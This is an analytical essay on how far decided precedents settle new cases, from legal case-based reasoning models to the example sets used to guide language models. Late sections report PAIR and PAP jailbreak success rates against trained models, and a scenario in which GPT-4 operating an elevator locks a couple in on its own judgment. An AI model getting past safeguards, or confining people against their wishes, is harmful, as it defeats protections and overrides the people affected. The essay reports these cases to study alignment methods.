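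In an example from Bench-Capon and Atkinson, a man named Mason accused the Jack Daniel distillery of taking his recipe for Lynchburg Lemonade. The recipe was unique but could be reverse engineered, and Mason had disclosed it in negotiations, although the distillery knew it was confidential. They construct a sequence of earlier cases for illustration. In one, the product's uniqueness outweighed the risk of reverse engineering. In another, the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential outweighed the plaintiff's disclosure in negotiations. If we compare whole cases, neither precedent forces a win for Mason, because each lacked one of the factors against him. If we compare issue by issue, the two precedents settle both points in his favor.

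Dividing cases into issues greatly reduces the number of precedents needed. In *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, Trevor Bench-Capon arranges CATO's factors in a tree of issues and sub-issues. No point in the tree depends on more than five considerations, so 2^5 = 32 precedents are always enough to settle it. Many points need fewer, and one precedent can help settle several points. He concludes that fewer than 150 precedents would settle the whole tree, even under the result model. That is a realistic number, since one program for predicting trade-secret decisions already used over 180 cases. The figure of 32 counts every combination of the five considerations. If each consideration always favors one particular side, the formula for the worst case gives at most 20.

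The saving comes from assuming that the issues are separate. Suppose the assistant divides its six factors into two groups of three, one about privacy and one about danger, and helps only if a request passes both tests. It then needs at most 6 precedents for each test, or 12 in total, instead of 35. But setting up the tests this way also means that a person's fame can never make up for some danger, even though no precedent established that.

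### Can findings along the way force too much?

Dividing a case into issues gives the model layers, because some findings depend on others. In an example from van Woerkom's thesis, a judge deciding on bail first uses a defendant's criminal record and education to assess whether he is likely to reoffend, and then weighs that risk against his ties to the community. If precedents can bind at the upper layer, they apply to more cases.

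Bench-Capon objects that they can then force the wrong outcome. In his example, Max folded his clothes but was inattentive in class, and his mother let him have ice cream. If she decided that good behavior at home outweighs bad behavior at school, his sister Emma, who made her bed but interrupted her teacher, must get ice cream too. But her father may reasonably think that interrupting a teacher is worse than not paying attention. A model that records only "behaved badly at school" for both children loses this difference.

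Prakken and van Woerkom (2025), in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, reply that their model doesn't have to lose it. In its simpler version, Max's case doesn't bind the father until someone finds that Emma, like Max, tidied her room. They admit that this doesn't capture that interrupting is worse. In the other version, intermediate findings are dimensions, so behavior at school can be better or worse. Emma interrupted her teacher and Max didn't, so his case doesn't establish that she behaved at least as well at school as he did, and her father may refuse her the ice cream. If she had only been inattentive, the precedent would force him to give it to her, since she had behaved better at home than Max.

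This answers the objection, but each precedent then settles a smaller share of the possible cases. Suppose a point in the tree depends on five findings, and each can come in three grades rather than being present or absent. By Gronau's formula, the maximum number of precedents for that point rises from 20 to 96. The same problem affects Bench-Capon's total of fewer than 150. Some of the considerations in his tree are findings, such as whether the plaintiff took adequate measures when dealing with outsiders, and his count treats each of them as either present or absent. If it matters how strong those measures were, 150 precedents may not be enough.

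## Measuring the undecided share

Most real case bases are incomplete, so it helps to know how much they leave undecided. The *settled share* is the proportion of fact situations for which a consistent case base forces an outcome. One can count every possible situation once, or weight each by how often it comes up.

If all 64 situations count equally, the assistant's two precedents settle 16 of them (25%) in the reason model and 8 (12.5%) in the result model. Now suppose that the person is a public figure (p1) in 90% of requests, that each of the other five factors is present in 10%, and that the factors occur independently.

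In the reason model, Precedent A settles every request with p1 and without d2 or d3. These make up 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of requests. Precedent B settles every request with d2 and without p2 or p3, which adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1%, for a total of 81%. In the result model, A also requires p2 and B also requires d3. Each appears in only a tenth of requests, so the total falls to 8.1%.

| | Every situation counted once | Weighted by frequency |
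|---|---|---|
| Result model | 12.5% | 8.1% |
| Reason model | 25% | 81% |

Weighting more than triples one figure and lowers the other, mostly because fame is the only factor present in 53% of requests. A settles these requests in the reason model, because fame was the assistant's whole reason for helping. A doesn't settle them in the result model, because the senator's divorce had also been in the newspapers.

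The weighted share depends on the requests as well as the precedents. If only 10% of requests concerned public figures, the same two precedents would settle 16.2% of all requests in the reason model. The share also depends on which factors occur together. If p1 is again present in 90% of requests, but askers are hostile exactly when they want to know where someone lives, the share rises from 81% to 89.1%, even though each factor is as common as before.

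### When rare situations should count for more

Weighting by frequency makes sense if all mistakes are about equally bad and future requests will resemble past ones. Neither is safe to assume for the assistant. In 19% of requests, the asker is hostile or the answer would reveal where someone lives. This group contains more than half of the undecided requests, and it is also where a wrong answer could get somebody hurt. If a mistake there is ten times as bad as elsewhere, giving those requests ten times the weight lowers the settled share from 81% to 57%.

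People may also seek out undecided cases. Someone who wants an address and learns which requests the precedents leave open will send those, even if they used to be rare. Similarly, few people will pay to litigate a dispute that a precedent clearly decides against them, so litigated cases probably make the law look less settled than it is for people who stay out of court.

Counting all situations equally gives combinations that never occur as much weight as everyday ones, and the result changes whenever an analyst adds a factor to the list.

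### Estimating the share from a sample

One can check 64 situations by hand, but not the 67 million that CATO's factors allow. A random sample is enough. Draw 1,000 requests from the assistant's records, list the factors in each, and test whether a precedent forces an outcome. If one does in 810 of them, the estimate is 81%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 1,000) ≈ 0.024,

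or about 2.4 percentage points either way. The margin doesn't depend on how many situations are possible. Halving it takes four times as many draws. Nobody has to decide any of the sampled requests, which makes this much cheaper than adding precedents.

A general sample measures rare requests less precisely. Only about 190 of the 1,000 would involve a hostile asker or someone's home, so the margin of error for that group would be about 7 points. Drawing 1,000 requests from that group would reduce it to about 3 points. Even if none of 1,000 sampled requests is undecided, the true undecided share could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 requests a day for a system that answers a million.

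If the precedents arrived at random, we can also estimate the undecided share by setting each one aside in turn and checking whether the others force its outcome. In the result model, the precedents whose outcomes the others do not force are the landmarks. If 50 of 1,000 precedents are landmarks, then about 5% of new cases are probably undecided, because a new case is just like one that was set aside. This works only if nobody selected the cases and a single monotone rule accounts for all the outcomes. A curated set of examples fails the first condition, since people usually choose its cases because they are instructive.

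### Contradictions make the figure meaningless

The settled share is defined only for consistent case bases. Van Woerkom and colleagues found that only 473 of the 5,873 records in the COMPAS reoffending data, or 8.1%, were consistent. (The assistant's figure in the result model is the same by coincidence.) Every record forces its own outcome for its own facts, so a program that checked only whether *some* outcome was forced would report that the records settle 100% of these people's cases, even though they force both outcomes in 91.9% of them.

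Two records cause much of the conflict. The 49-year-old woman who reoffended forces "reoffends" for almost 5,000 people, and the 23-year-old man who did not reoffend forces "does not reoffend" for over 4,000. Since there are 5,873 people in total, these two records must force both outcomes for more than 3,100 of them.

When a case base is inconsistent, it is better to report three numbers: how often the precedents force exactly one outcome, how often they force both, and how often they force neither. A single bad decision, such as declining a request where everything favors helping, can raise the naive share of forced cases to 100%, which could be mistaken for progress.

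### Undecided cases are those where rules disagree

We can also describe the gap in terms of rules. A rule *fits* a case base if it gives every precedent its recorded outcome. In the result model, if the case base is consistent, a situation is undecided exactly when two monotone rules that fit the case base give that situation different outcomes.

Suppose the case base forces "help" for a request Y. Then the assistant helped in some precedent X, and Y is at least as strong for helping as X. Every fitting rule helps with X, and a monotone rule that helps with X must also help with Y, so all the fitting rules help with Y. The same argument works for "decline". So if two fitting rules disagree about a request, the request is undecided.

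Now suppose that Y is undecided, and consider two rules:

- The *cautious* rule helps exactly when the case base forces "help".
- The *generous* rule declines exactly when the case base forces "decline".

Both rules are monotone, because an outcome that is forced for one request is also forced for any request that is stronger for that outcome. Both also fit the precedents, because every precedent forces its own outcome for its own facts, and in a consistent case base no other precedent forces the opposite. The cautious rule declines Y, since "help" isn't forced, and the generous rule helps with Y, since "decline" isn't forced. So two fitting monotone rules disagree about Y, which completes the proof.

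The proof also works for the reason model if one trims the precedents first. For the assistant, the cautious rule then helps in 8 situations and the generous rule in 56, and they differ in exactly the 48 undecided ones. There are millions of monotone rules over six factors, but comparing these two is enough to find every undecided situation.

The cautious rule also strengthens Liu and colleagues' result about consistent case bases. Their classifiers may leave some situations undetermined. Because the cautious rule never does, every consistent case base has a fitting classifier that gives one of the two outcomes in every situation.

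### Version spaces

In machine learning, the *version space* is the set of all rules in a chosen family that fit the examples so far. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell used the term in *Generalization as Search* (1982) and tracked the version space by its boundaries, the most specific and the most general rules that still fit. For monotone rules, each boundary contains just one rule, with the cautious rule at the specific boundary and the generous rule at the general one.

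The *region of disagreement* is the set of cases on which at least two rules in the version space differ. For monotone rules, this region is the set of undecided situations, by the proof above. The settled share is the probability that a new case falls outside the region.

*A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) defines a version space compression set as a smallest subset of the examples that leaves the version space unchanged. For monotone rules in the result model, this subset consists of the landmarks. Deleting a landmark leaves its own facts undecided, which adds rules to the version space.

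Some learning programs use the region of disagreement to save work. CAL, named after its inventors Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, processes cases as they arrive and requests the right answer only when the surviving rules disagree. The assistant's developers could do the same by sending only undecided requests to a person. The number they would have to send depends on how fast the region shrinks.

### Shrinking the gap by assumption

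A version space depends on the family of rules one starts with. A smaller family produces fewer disagreements, so the undecided share shrinks even though nobody has decided any new examples.

Suppose the assistant's developers assume all six factors carry equal weight. The rule must then be to help when the factors for helping outnumber those against by at least some whole number t. In Precedent A, the factors for helping were ahead by one and the assistant helped, so t is at most 1. In Precedent B, they were behind by one and it declined, so t is at least 0. The two remaining rules, t = 0 and t = 1, differ only on ties, which make up 20 of the 64 situations. So the precedents now seem to settle the other 44, compared with 8 in the result model.

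The other 36 come from the assumption, which the assistant's own reasons contradict. In A it judged that fame outweighs family privacy, and helped. In B it judged that revealing someone's home outweighs fame, and declined. Both judgments weigh one factor against one other, so no rule with equal weights allows them both. The developers can see the mistake because the assistant recorded its reasons. If it had recorded only outcomes, they could have believed that two examples settled over two thirds of all situations.

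A narrower family of rules is reasonable when there is good evidence that decisions follow a simple rule. But anyone who reports a settled share should say which family they assumed.

### Law as a set of linear rules

In *The Binding Force of Law*, a draft paper on why independent judges follow precedent, Sigstad and Spamann model the law as a version space. They describe each case by k numbers, one for each relevant feature. A rule gives each feature a weight, and the plaintiff wins if the weighted sum reaches a threshold. At any time, the law is the set of all such linear rules that agree with the outcomes of past cases.

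A new case lies in the *penumbra* if it would go to the plaintiff under one surviving rule and to the defendant under another. The probability that the next case falls there is the undecided share for linear rules, and it measures how much freedom judges still have. In the model, judges choose the outcome they prefer when a case lies in the penumbra. They follow the law in all other cases because their colleagues would punish them for an outcome that no surviving rule supports.

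Linear rules can settle cases that a fortiori reasoning leaves open. Suppose past decisions label a 30-year-old with 5 prior offenses and a 40-year-old with 15 as high-risk. Neither decision settles the case of a 35-year-old with 10 a fortiori, because he is older than the first person and has fewer offenses than the second. But he is halfway between them, so any linear rule that puts both above the threshold puts him above it too. Linear rules can also leave open cases that a fortiori reasoning settles, because they don't assume that the direction of each feature is known. The weight on prior offenses can be negative, so having more of them could count in a person's favor until the decided cases rule that out.

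Sigstad and Spamann prove that the probability of the penumbra never rises as decisions accumulate, provided no judge overrules a precedent. Each decision can only remove rules from the set, so any two remaining rules that give different outcomes for a case were already in the set before the decision. Overruling brings rules back. In the model, a judge overrules when the outcome she wants is worth more to her than the cost of removing the precedents in her way.

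The draft illustrates this with US Supreme Court cases on racial classifications, which it places on two scales from 0 to 1:

| Case | Prominence of race | Strength of the government's interest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brown* (1954) | 1.0 | 0.1 | struck down |
| *Korematsu* (1944) | 0.8 | 0.95 | upheld |
| *Grutter* (2003) | 0.3 | 0.85 | upheld |
| *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023) | 0.7 | 0.65 | struck down |

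According to Sigstad and Spamann, the 2023 decision overruled *Grutter* and removed its constraint. With these numbers, however, the Court could have reached the same outcome without overruling *Grutter*, because the linear rule "strike down a measure when race is more prominent than the government's interest is strong" gives the recorded outcome in all four cases. The two numbers leave out most of what the opinions discuss, so this doesn't show that the Court left *Grutter* intact. It shows that a model with so few features can fail to capture a conflict that lawyers consider obvious.

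### Who decides first

Sigstad and Spamann also argue that the law depends on the order in which cases arrive. In their example, two cases have a single feature, with values 0.5 and 0.8. One judge leans toward plaintiffs and the other toward defendants. If the pro-plaintiff judge decides the 0.5 case and the pro-defendant judge then decides the 0.8 case, the plaintiff wins at 0.5 and loses at 0.8, so every surviving rule treats higher values as favoring the defendant. If the judges trade places, the plaintiff loses at 0.5 and wins at 0.8, so every surviving rule treats higher values as favoring the plaintiff. The law in the second case is the reverse of the law in the first, except for a trivial rule that ignores the facts.

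The cases come in the same order both times, though, so changing which judge hears which case reverses the law. If each judge kept the same case and only the order changed, the result would be the same.

The conclusion is still right, and a small change to the example supports it. Suppose everyone already agrees that higher values favor the plaintiff. The plaintiffs' judge hears the 0.5 case, and the defendants' judge hears the 0.8 case. If the 0.5 case comes first, the plaintiff wins it and must then also win at 0.8. If the 0.8 case comes first, the defendant wins it and must then also win at 0.5. Whichever judge goes first decides both cases, and neither judge breaks the law.

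### How many cases make every rule nearly right

In the draft, Sigstad and Spamann also address how fast the law becomes settled. Suppose one fixed linear rule produced all the outcomes and the cases arrive at random. They claim that after some constant multiple of (k + log(1/δ))/ε cases, with probability at least 1 − δ, every surviving rule agrees with the true one on all but a share ε of new cases.

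The standard guarantee is weaker. Høgsgaard (2025), in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, gives it as

(d · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε,

where d is the family's *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases for which every pattern of outcomes fits some rule. For linear rules d is k + 1, so the draft's bound lacks the factor log(1/ε). Some methods do reach the faster rate, for example by taking a majority vote among many rules, each fitted to part of the data. But the draft's claim is about *every* surviving rule. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) confirms that the version with the extra factor is the best possible general guarantee for methods that must output a rule from the family.

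The extra factor has a noticeable but modest effect. With five features and 95% confidence, the explicit formula that Høgsgaard quotes guarantees that every surviving rule is at least 95% accurate after about 2,950 cases. Guaranteeing 99.5% accuracy, which is one tenth the error, takes about 38,400 cases, or 13 times as many. Without the extra factor, it would take about 10 times as many.

Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, identifies when the factor is avoidable. It depends on the size of the largest set of cases in which, starting from some rule in the family, one can change the outcome of any single case, keep the others fixed, and still match a rule in the family. If such sets can be arbitrarily large, no guarantee that covers every distribution of cases can drop the logarithm. For linear rules with one feature, the largest set has 2 cases, so the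 draft's rate holds. With two or more features there is no limit, because a straight line can separate any one of finitely many points on a circle from the rest. The logarithm still disappears for some distributions, including bell-shaped ones when the boundary must pass through the center.

### Nearly right rules can leave everything open

The draft says that about k/ε cases are needed to reduce disagreement among the surviving rules below ε. This omits a logarithmic factor and, more importantly, confuses disagreement between two rules with the size of the penumbra. If every surviving rule is within ε of the truth, any two of them differ on at most a fraction 2ε of cases. The penumbra contains every case on which at least one pair differs, so it can be far larger.

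Suppose that cases have two features and lie evenly around a circle, and that the true rule is that the defendant always wins. After 1,000 random cases, all won by defendants, a rule survives, meaning it fits all the decisions, if it favors the plaintiff only within one of the gaps between neighboring cases. The widest gap covers about 0.75% of the circle on average, so even the worst surviving rule is typically wrong about fewer than one new case in a hundred. But every new case that isn't an exact repeat falls into some gap, where at least one surviving rule favors the plaintiff. The decisions therefore settle only exact repeats, and the penumbra still has probability 1.

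The extra logarithm appears because the worst rule can use the widest gap on the circle. The average gap is 0.1% of the circle, and the ratio of the widest gap to the average grows like the logarithm of the number of cases.

Sigstad and Spamann assume that cases spread over an area, which rules out a perfect circle. But a thin ring satisfies this assumption, and a thin enough ring keeps nearly every case open for as long as one likes.

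Learning theorists measure this effect with the *disagreement coefficient*. They start with a rule h and all the rules that differ from it on at most a share r of cases. They then find the probability that at least two of these rules disagree on a random case, and divide it by r. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all r. If it is small, the region of disagreement shrinks quickly once all the surviving rules are nearly right.

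*Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) shows that the coefficient is 2 for a simple threshold on a line, such as an age limit. Thresholds close to the true one can lie on either side of it, so the region is at most twice as wide as the largest error. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) describes the opposite extreme, with n equally likely cases and n rules that are each wrong about a different case. Each rule is wrong about only 1/n of the cases, but the rules disagree somewhere on every case, so the coefficient is n. On the circle, the coefficient has no upper limit.

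Hanneke also bounds the region of disagreement directly. After m random cases, its probability is at most a constant times (n + log(1/δ))/m, where n is the largest size of the version space compression set so far. For monotone rules this set consists of the landmarks, so the bound, like the estimate from setting precedents aside, is small when there are few landmarks among many random cases. On the circle, removing any case would change the version space, so n equals m and the bound is uninformative.

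### Do k + 1 cases pin down a rule?

Sigstad and Spamann say that two cases can determine a rule with one feature, such as an age limit, that a test with five factors needs at least six cases, and that an area of law with seven features needs at least eight landmark cases. Each of these numbers is k + 1, the VC dimension of linear rules on k features.

The age limit example works if ages are whole numbers and the two cases fall immediately on either side of the limit, such as a 17-year-old who is too young and an 18-year-old who isn't. If ages can take any value, as features can in the draft's model, everyone between 17 and 18 is still undecided. Cases at 10 and 40 would leave almost thirty years undecided.

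A VC dimension of k + 1 means that there are k + 1 cases that a court could decide in any combination and still follow some rule in the family. It doesn't determine whether other cases remain open once the court has decided those, so it doesn't measure how many cases settle a rule.

With yes-or-no factors, k + 1 can be far too low an estimate of how many precedents are needed. The rule "help when more factors favor helping than declining" is linear, so with six factors the estimate is 7, but settling the rule takes 35 precedents, even for someone who knows in advance that it is linear. Slightly changing the weights can flip any one of those 35 outcomes without affecting any other situation, so all 35 are needed.

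The number k + 1 can also be too high. If everyone knows which side each factor favors, two precedents are enough to settle the rule that the assistant helps exactly when the person is a public figure. More features still usually call for more precedents, but the number needed is not always k + 1.

### How much one precedent contributes

Researchers in case-based reasoning, the branch of AI that solves new problems by adapting old solutions, have long measured how useful each stored case is. Barry Smyth and Mark Keane did so in *Remembering to Forget* (1995) because large case libraries were slowing programs down, and they wanted to delete cases without losing the ability to solve problems. They defined the *coverage* of a case as the set of problems it can help solve, and called a case *pivotal* if no other case in the library could solve it. Since nobody can list all possible problems,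 they tested the stored cases against one another, assuming that these were representative of the problems a program would face.

Replacing "solves" with "forces" turns coverage into the set of situations a precedent settles, and pivotal cases into landmarks. But solving is a much weaker relation than forcing. A program solves a problem when it finds a similar enough case and can adapt its solution, and two stored cases may lead to different solutions to the same problem. High coverage therefore means that the program will usually have an answer, even if the cases don't rule out others.

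Klein (2008), in *Modesty, of a Sort, in the Setting of Precedents*, instead measures a precedent's strength by how much judges agree when they apply it. In this thought experiment, 100 randomly chosen judges read a precedent and then decide a large and varied set of hypothetical claims on the same broad issue, following the precedent as faithfully as they can. The precedent's score is the percentage of judges in the majority on each claim, averaged over all the claims. A very strong precedent would score close to 100% and a very weak one close to 50%.

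If a case base settled 81% of the claims and the judges split evenly on the rest, average agreement would be about 90%. In practice, agreement can be higher or lower than this calculation predicts. Judges may agree about an undecided case because all the factors favor the same side, or because they share values that appear in no precedent. They may also disagree about a case that is settled under the formal model, because they read the facts differently. For example, the assistant's precedents can't settle a case until somebody has judged whether the asker is hostile.

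Klein's approach accounts for that kind of vagueness, which the settled share leaves out because it takes the factors as given. One of his examples is the Supreme Court's ruling that nobody may be executed for a crime committed before the age of 18. Almost any two judges would apply it alike, because it depends on a date of birth. Under another ruling, judges must use four factors to decide whether land around a house is tied closely enough to the home to share its protection against searches. That test leaves much more room for disagreement, even among judges who know it by heart.

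Nobody can run the experiment with 100 judges, so Klein estimated the constraint himself by reading 330 constitutional decisions from ten Supreme Court terms between 1966 and 2006. The Court stated a new rule in 182 of them, and in 91 of those the rule constrained later judges more than the losing side's proposal would have. Rehnquist wrote such a rule in 17 of his 38 opinions, and O'Connor in 2 of her 21. Klein coded every case alone and compared each rule only with the alternative the Court had rejected, so his figures can be used to rank justices roughly but not to estimate how many future cases any of the rules would settle.

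## How much of a language model's behavior examples settle

Klein could only imagine giving one precedent to 100 judges, but a researcher can easily give many language models the same guidance and compare their responses to thousands of requests. Researchers have mostly done this with written principles. Developers also guide models with decided examples, and researchers can use the same method to test how many requests those examples settle.

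### Principles and examples

In constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a model uses them to criticize and rank draft responses. These rankings guide the training of the final model. The principles can be very general. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes an experiment with a single principle, roughly that the model should do what is good for humanity. The resulting model was better at detecting harm than one trained on human ratings.

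Caputo worries that nobody can predict what a principle like "be just" implies for a new request. A model given that principle has to rely on how people used the word "just" in its training text. Decided cases make the word's meaning more specific. Developers choose the cases, so they should have a better idea of what a model will infer from them.

Examples also make agreement easier. Two people may agree that a website should treat a 12-year-old differently from an adult, even if one cares about harm to the child and the other about the parents' authority. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", and Caputo thinks collecting such agreements would let people with different values guide the same model.

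However, examples are open to interpretation too. Caputo recalls Hart's story of a father who takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave. The boy can't tell from this alone which features of the act matter, such as which hand his father used. Any two cases have countless similarities and differences. Developers could add examples until a model can work out which differences matter, but Caputo calls it "impracticable" to cover almost every possible case. He would combine principles with examples. People would choose the principles, a model would generate cases that test what the principles mean, and people would decide those cases.

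The counts for monotone rules suggest that this is too pessimistic about simple rules and about right for complicated ones. Seven well-chosen decisions were enough to settle the assistant's priority list, but it took 35 to settle the rule that counts factors. But both numbers depend on everyone already agreeing on the six factors, and Caputo's main complaint is that nobody has a good way to choose them.

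### Example sets in practice

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) made an early proposal for building an example set. They collected 33 requests for legal advice, many from Reddit, and held workshops where 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of response would be appropriate and which facts would affect that judgment. One request came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data. The experts wanted to know where the company operates, whether children play its games, and whether its advertisers collect data too.

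GPT-4 then wrote new versions of each request by varying one of these facts. Members of the public were to rate possible responses to each version and correct versions that made no sense. Feng and colleagues were still looking for a way to tell when they had collected enough judgments. A settled share would help by showing how much each new batch of decisions adds.

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) applies past decisions directly to new cases. A program retrieves the past cases whose text is most similar to the new one, and a person or a language model marks those that apply. The decisions in the marked cases then determine the new decision. Chen and Zhang tested this on comments that moderators of three Reddit communities had to decide whether to keep or remove, and on social media posts that two groups of people had rated for toxicity.

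In four of the five groups, the method reproduced the group's judgments more accurately than written guidelines did. The gain was 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when people marked the cases and 20.8 to 32.9 points when language models did. The participants also made a final decision that didn't have to follow the cases they had marked. In those four groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines, so it seems to matter that past decisions are binding.

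However, the past cases bind less strictly here than in the result model, because someone first has to judge which ones are similar enough to apply, and two people can reasonably mark different cases. The method also produces a decision even when the past cases don't force a particular outcome, so its accuracy doesn't show how many new cases they settle.

Developers can also use examples during training. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about detailed safety rules before it responds. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compared such rules with a brief general instruction accompanied by illustrative cases. They trained two small open models on 500 harmful requests, using reasoning that referred either to the detailed rules or to the cases. They then attacked the models with PAIR and PAP, two automated methods of rewording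 a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Attack | No added training | Detailed rules | Brief instruction and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | PAIR | 44.4 | 38.0 | 30.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | PAP | 19.4 | 15.0 | 12.2 |
| Deepthought-8B | PAIR | 84.0 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| Deepthought-8B | PAP | 48.7 | 39.7 | 31.1 |

Cases did better than detailed rules in every row, but the comparison both adds cases and removes most of the rules, so some of the gain may come from the shorter rules. Jin and colleagues suspect that long lists make a model concentrate on the hazards included and overlook others. Cases can also do worse than no guidance. When the researchers put the guidance in LLaMA-3-8B's prompt instead of training on it, PAIR attacks succeeded 72% of the time with cases, 78% with detailed rules, and 44% with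 neither.

The full method, case-augmented deliberative alignment, uses reinforcement learning on 500 harmful requests. The model loses a point for complying, gets nothing for a bare refusal, and earns a point for a refusal with reasoning. A further penalty limits how far it drifts from the original model. PAIR's success rate against LLaMA-3-8B fell from 44.4% to 20.4%. On a test for needless refusals, the model answered 89.1% of harmless requests, up slightly from 88.0%.

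The correct response to all 500 requests was to refuse. As precedents, they could therefore force "decline" in some situations but never "help". The trained model still answers most harmless requests, so that behavior must have another source, probably the original model's tendencies, which the penalty for drifting from that model helps to preserve.

Leading developers mix examples with principles. According to *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), only two official, up-to-date documents of this kind are public: OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The Model Spec has the more explicit hierarchy of rules, and it illustrates them with worked examples. In one example about tobacco companies, mentioned in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues,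 2025), the model should write the business plan the user wants without raising moral concerns. The rule an example illustrates can serve as its stated reason, so the example is much like a precedent in the reason model.

### Adapting the formal models

The formal models assume a fixed list of factors, each of which always favors the same outcome. Requests to a language model arrive as free text, and different requests raise different considerations. Some considerations also don't inherently favor either outcome. The experts who discussed the game company wanted to know where it operates, but there is no established ranking of places by how much they favor a detailed answer. Unless an analyst ranks the places, an example about a company in California applies only to companies in California.

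Responses also come in more than two kinds. Feng and colleagues used five: a warning that the request may break the content policy, a refusal that recommends a professional, a general answer, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each kind, such as whether a specific answer is acceptable, keeps each decision to two outcomes.

Alternatively, we can rank responses by how much help they give. Suppose the assistant can decline, give a general answer or give a full answer. If it gave a general answer in one example, it must give at least that much help whenever the case for helping is at least as strong, and at most that much whenever the case is no stronger. The examples may then settle a request only partly, ruling out declining but leaving open how much detail to give. Asking a follow-up question doesn't fit into this ranking, so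 whether to ask one must be treated as a separate yes-or-no question.

Examples that settle the kind of response may still leave a lot open. In one scenario from Zhang and colleagues, a user in a dangerous area asks how to build tools for self-defense. All the OpenAI models they tested refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe, while others just refused, yet the study's graders found every response compliant with the Model Spec.

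The biggest difference is that a trained model always responds, usually without revealing whether an example settled the matter. A judge can say that no precedent governs a case and explain how she decided it anyway. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a dialogue in which GPT-4 operated an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. During a deadly epidemic, a couple who seemed unaware of the lockdown wanted to go to the lobby. The model kept them locked in the elevator for their safety, but later released them because continued confinement might do more harm. The laws didn't determine how to weigh infection against confinement, but the model still had to act.

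Requiring a choice can also hide a model's indecision. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy. When the models could also answer that the two were equal or that it depends, they did so in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons across models. A test with only two options would have recorded a preference every time. A model may have a firm preference that none of its examples support, so these neutral answers don't measure what a set of examples leaves undecided.

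### Open cases and disagreements

It is easy to confuse three quantities:

- The *undecided share* is the proportion of requests for which the examples force no outcome.
- *Model disagreement* is how often models built from the same guidance respond differently.
- *Reader disagreement* is how often people or models who read the guidance reach different verdicts about what it requires.

Researchers can measure how often models disagree without first settling on a list of factors, which makes disagreement an attractive substitute for the undecided share. Monotone rules that fit the same examples differ only on undecided requests, so if models behave like such rules, the share of requests on which they disagree can't exceed the undecided share.

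Using disagreement in this way is older than language models. Zhang and colleagues relate their method to query by committee, a technique from 1992 that measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) showed that models from the same training process could do equally well on ordinary test data and still behave differently in new conditions. Some of the paper's medical image classifiers differed only in the random numbers used in training, yet their accuracy varied noticeably on images from an unfamiliar type of camera.

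But disagreement can badly misrepresent what is undecided. Suppose five models receive the assistant's two precedents, and people send 1,000 requests with the frequencies assumed earlier, so that the precedents settle 810 and leave 190 undecided. Each model makes a mistake on 3% of the settled requests and, out of habit, helps with 90% of the undecided ones. Even if the models' choices are independent of one another, the expected numbers are:

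| | All five models agree | At least two models differ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 696 | 114 | 810 |
| Undecided | 112 | 78 | 190 |
| Total | 808 | 192 | 1,000 |

The models disagree on 192 requests and the precedents leave 190 undecided, but only 78 requests are in both groups. In the other 114 disagreements, the precedents force an outcome and at least one model gets it wrong. A developer who looked only at disagreements would miss the other 112 undecided requests, where the models agree because they all tend to help.

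Real models probably agree even more often on undecided requests, since developers train them on similar text with similar methods. Readers share habits too, and they make mistakes. A single grader may contradict itself, for example by finding that a response breaks no individual rule but breaks the rules as a whole. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* proposes a metric for such inconsistencies.

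Technical standards also leave some cases undecided. In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where 5G mobile network standards don't determine how to handle a valid message. They distinguish a gap, where the text gives no rule, from a fork, where it allows two or more incompatible actions. They identified 197 problems, of which experts accepted 185. In tests, 60 of the problems made two independent implementations behave differently. In one case, the same message ended a single data session on one implementation and cut off the device's entire connection on the other.

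Dang and colleagues found the problems in the text before they tested implementations. If they had relied on comparing implementations, they would have missed every gap that both developers filled in the same way, and they could have mistaken programming errors for gaps in the standard.

### Stress-testing the Model Spec

The largest study of model disagreement so far tested written principles, not sets of examples. Zhang and colleagues began with 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three models write requests in which the two values conflict. For many of these requests, the models also wrote versions in which the user leans toward one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which the researchers selected a diverse set of about 300,000. In one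 scenario, a user who is about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without any caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the scenarios. Claude 4 Opus first described a range of strategies for each value, from strongly opposing it (0) to strongly favoring it (6), and then scored each response by matching it to one of them. The disagreement score is the larger of two standard deviations, one for the models' scores on each value.

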